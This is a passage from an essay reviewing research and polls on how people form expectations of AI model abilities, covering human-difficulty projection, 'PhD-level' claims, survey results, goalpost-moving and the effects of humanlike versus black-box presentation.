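Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better model can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who notices the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. After seeing the second model solve an advanced calculus problem, the user gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus problems, and it gets a third of them wrong.

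To test for this in real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. They used the score

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the estimated belief that the answer is right, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. An *α* of 1 represents a user who relies on a model when at least 50% confident, and an *α* of 99 one who needs to be 99% confident. After averaging and rescaling, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight for the first user (0.569) and the lowest for the second (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes are costly.

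The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the highest score for the more careful user was only 0.392, from a small model called Alpaca. When *α* is 99, the score is roughly how much people doubt, on average, that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. The scores therefore show a larger problem, which is that people would have given these questions about a 60% chance of a right answer, whichever of the eight models they were using.

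### Are the same tasks hard for people and models?

Projecting human difficulty onto a model misleads people only if that difficulty is a poor predictor of the model's mistakes, and how well it predicts them can change from one generation of models to the next. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But at every level of difficulty, even the larger and more extensively trained models made some mistakes that people failed to spot, so users could not safely rely on them even for easy questions.

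A user who assumed that these models find the same questions hard as people do would therefore have been right about the general trend but would have trusted the models too much on easy questions. In Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, describes this mismatch between people's sense of difficulty and models' performance as a main concern about reliability.

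The models in that study are now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples can't show how common the failures were, and those models date from 2024. No one seems to have directly repeated the study with models from late 2026, but two 2026 studies address parts of the question.

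*The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with people on 200 Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgements per puzzle. Models generally did better on puzzles where more of the human judgements were correct. The mid-sized Aya Expanse 32B was 17.8% accurate on puzzles where all three judgements were wrong and 46.8% accurate where all three were correct. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol was 72.5% accurate on the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong. A user who expected GPT-5.6 Sol to fail on those puzzles would usually have been wrong, although three judgements are too few to show that a puzzle is hard for everyone.

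*Artificial Effort* (2026) tests models on tasks that behavioural economists use to make people work for a payment. The models got 100% of the additions right and 97.6% of the problems in which they had to find two numbers with a given sum. They did poorly at counting the zeros in a large grid, which economists consider less demanding for people than addition. Someone who saw a model miscount the zeros might wrongly doubt its ability to add.

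How hard people find a task therefore still seems to be a useful but unreliable guide, much as the time they need was in the reanalysis of METR's tasks.

### "PhD-level" claims and charts with one human line

Developers and journalists often describe a model by comparing it with a person. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened the model to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Journalists make the same sort of comparison in headlines about bar exams and IQ scores.

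A "PhD-level" score usually means a model can answer questions that people with a PhD in the subject can answer. But people get a PhD for original research, which takes years and requires them to choose a problem, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and defend the result. Readers who know this may assume the model can do these things too. They shouldn't, because two models in Epoch AI's experiment failed to invent a training method as good as a human one.

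Charts can hide differences between human baselines. A chart in Stanford University's annual AI Index shows progress on many benchmarks, with human performance on each set to 100% and drawn as a single flat line. This makes it easy to see how fast models are improving. But GLUE's human baseline comes from non-experts, while MMLU's expert baseline is an estimate of how a hypothetical panel of specialists would score. Both become 100% on the chart, so crossing the line looks like the same achievement. The line also doesn't show how much people's scores vary.

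The way a company presents a model can have a lasting effect on what users think of it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants used it to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. Before they started, they saw a page with a model's name and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw a description of the model they would actually use, another third saw one of a better model, and the rest saw one of a weaker model.

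Before using a language model, participants rated how intelligent it seemed on a seven-point scale. Those who had read about a better model gave it 5.46 on average, those who had read an accurate description gave it 5.33, and those who had read about a weaker model gave it 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not the description, but it didn't predict how participants' opinions changed. Those changes depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it.

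How a model is presented can also affect which mental capacities people think it has. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) covered 40 such capacities and found that describing models as companions changed participants' answers.

Morabito and colleagues' page compared the model with other models, not with people, and neither Dreyfuss and Raux nor Vafa and colleagues tested headlines or charts. The effect of "PhD-level" claims is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one, because these claims describe success at very hard tasks, which raised expectations most in the maths experiment. But readers may also discount what a company says about its own product. Researchers could test this by showing one group a "PhD-level" claim and another the same model's success rates on easy and hard tasks, then asking both to predict how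 the model would do on new tasks.

### What people say in surveys

In January 2025, Elon University surveyed 500 American adults who used language models. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, reports the results. One question was "Do you think the LLMs you use are:", where LLM stands for large language model. The table paraphrases the six possible answers:

| Answer | Share of users |
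|---|---|
| Much smarter than the user | 26% |
| Slightly smarter | 23% |
| Equally smart | 18% |
| Slightly less smart | 9% |
| Much less smart | 10% |
| Don't know | 14% |

Among the 52% of American adults who used language models at the time, nearly half thought the models were smarter than themselves. That is about a quarter of all American adults.

Only 39% of users said the model they used most showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. So some people must have called a model smarter than themselves without believing it often reasons. They may have meant that it knows more than they do.

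YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a July 2026 poll of 1,110 American adults, including people who don't use AI. The poll asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person, and 33% answered "better", 29% "worse" and 25% "about the same". The figures were almost identical for the average college professor, at 30% "better" and 29% "worse". "Better" led "worse" by 27 points for a high school student and by 45 points for a toddler.

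The answers also partly reflected how much people respected the person or group AI was compared with. AI's lead over the average person was only four points, but it was 13 points over Democrats and 15 over Republicans, mainly because supporters of each party rated the other party's members poorly. Fifty-two percent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% said it was better than Joe Biden. Of the 14 people on the list, including the respondents themselves, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson came out ahead of AI.

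People gave more varied answers about particular abilities. In the same poll, 44% said AI was better than people at questions that need factual knowledge and 18% said it was worse. For questions that need creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. Another poll, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, asked how capable AI is now "compared to people who do these things professionally", which makes it an expert comparison:

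| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% |

People's answers varied widely across tasks, which suggests that the bias toward seeing AI as one unified intelligence is weaker when a question names specific tasks than when it asks how smart AI is overall.

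Opinions of AI don't always improve as models do. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement. The share of people who thought AI did better than humans grew for only one activity in the survey, helping students with homework, where it rose from 26% to 29%.

### Moving the goalposts

People can also make the opposite mistake and decide, each time a machine succeeds at something, that it never required intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes this argument to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thinks people do it to preserve what is distinctive about humans. Chess, for example, used to stand for thinking in general, but became less important in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The article notes that when GPT-4.5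 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result was barely news.

Most people in 1995 would probably have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman, but they too would have been projecting human abilities onto it. Everyone they knew who could discuss science fluently and draft a will could also count the letters in a word, so they would have expected the same of a machine. Standards have changed partly because people have learned that a machine with the first two abilities may lack the third.

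Changing a test is reasonable if it turns out to measure less than people thought. Chess became weaker evidence of general ability after Deep Blue showed that a machine can play at a world-class level without being able to do anything else. The imitation game has a similar weakness, because the 1960s chatbot ELIZA did about as well in it as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 won the game, but ELIZA's result would be a good reason to doubt the game even if GPT-4.5 had lost.

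Some changes of standard are harder to defend. If a critic responds to every success by demanding something that hardly any person can do, such as making a revolutionary discovery, the new standard doesn't test for human-level ability. It also matters when the critic announces the standard. ARC Prize wasn't changing its standard when it denied that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run proved AGI, because it had set out this position in advance. Someone who rejects a test only after a model has passed it may still be right, but needs to give a reason that doesn't depend on what passed it.

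An old result still holds after someone designs a better test. Deep Blue played better chess than Kasparov, even if this revealed little about its other abilities.

### Presentations that improve judgement

Making AI seem less human may improve people's judgement. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two kinds of maths problem. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or the AI, and saw after each choice whether the answer was right. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind.

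The best decision was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, for an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving all the problems to the AI would average 13.2, and giving them all to people would average 10.1.

For 59 participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as actively doing things. The other 58 used the same AI, but the researchers called it a "black box" and removed everything that made it sound like a person.

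| Final decision | Humanlike AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| People for blue problems, AI for green | 55% | 73% |

Participants who used the black box made the best decision more often, although both groups had the same opportunity to learn. This fits an earlier finding, mentioned in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, that people expect humanlike systems to be better at tasks suited to human intelligence. But the experiment was small, and the improvement was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Dreyfuss and Raux also changed the name, the typing and the wording at once, so it is unclear which mattered most.

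The results for the humanlike AI also show that separate scores for each kind of task may not be enough. The two kinds of problem had different colours and participants saw the result of every choice, yet a third of this group still gave every problem to the AI. Feedback helped in Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment too, but didn't eliminate the expectation that AI would do better. The review mentions a study in which prompting people to think slowly and deliberately about an AI system gave them a more accurate idea of what knowledge it used.

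Chatbots could also warn users who are likely to expect too much of them. Vafa and colleagues showed that people's conclusions are fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's expectations and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the first question was answered correctly. After a user sees a model solve an advanced calculus problem, a chatbot could use such predictions to warn that the model still makes mistakes in basic calculus. The researchers suggest studying interfaces that show people where a model performs well, but they haven't tested one.
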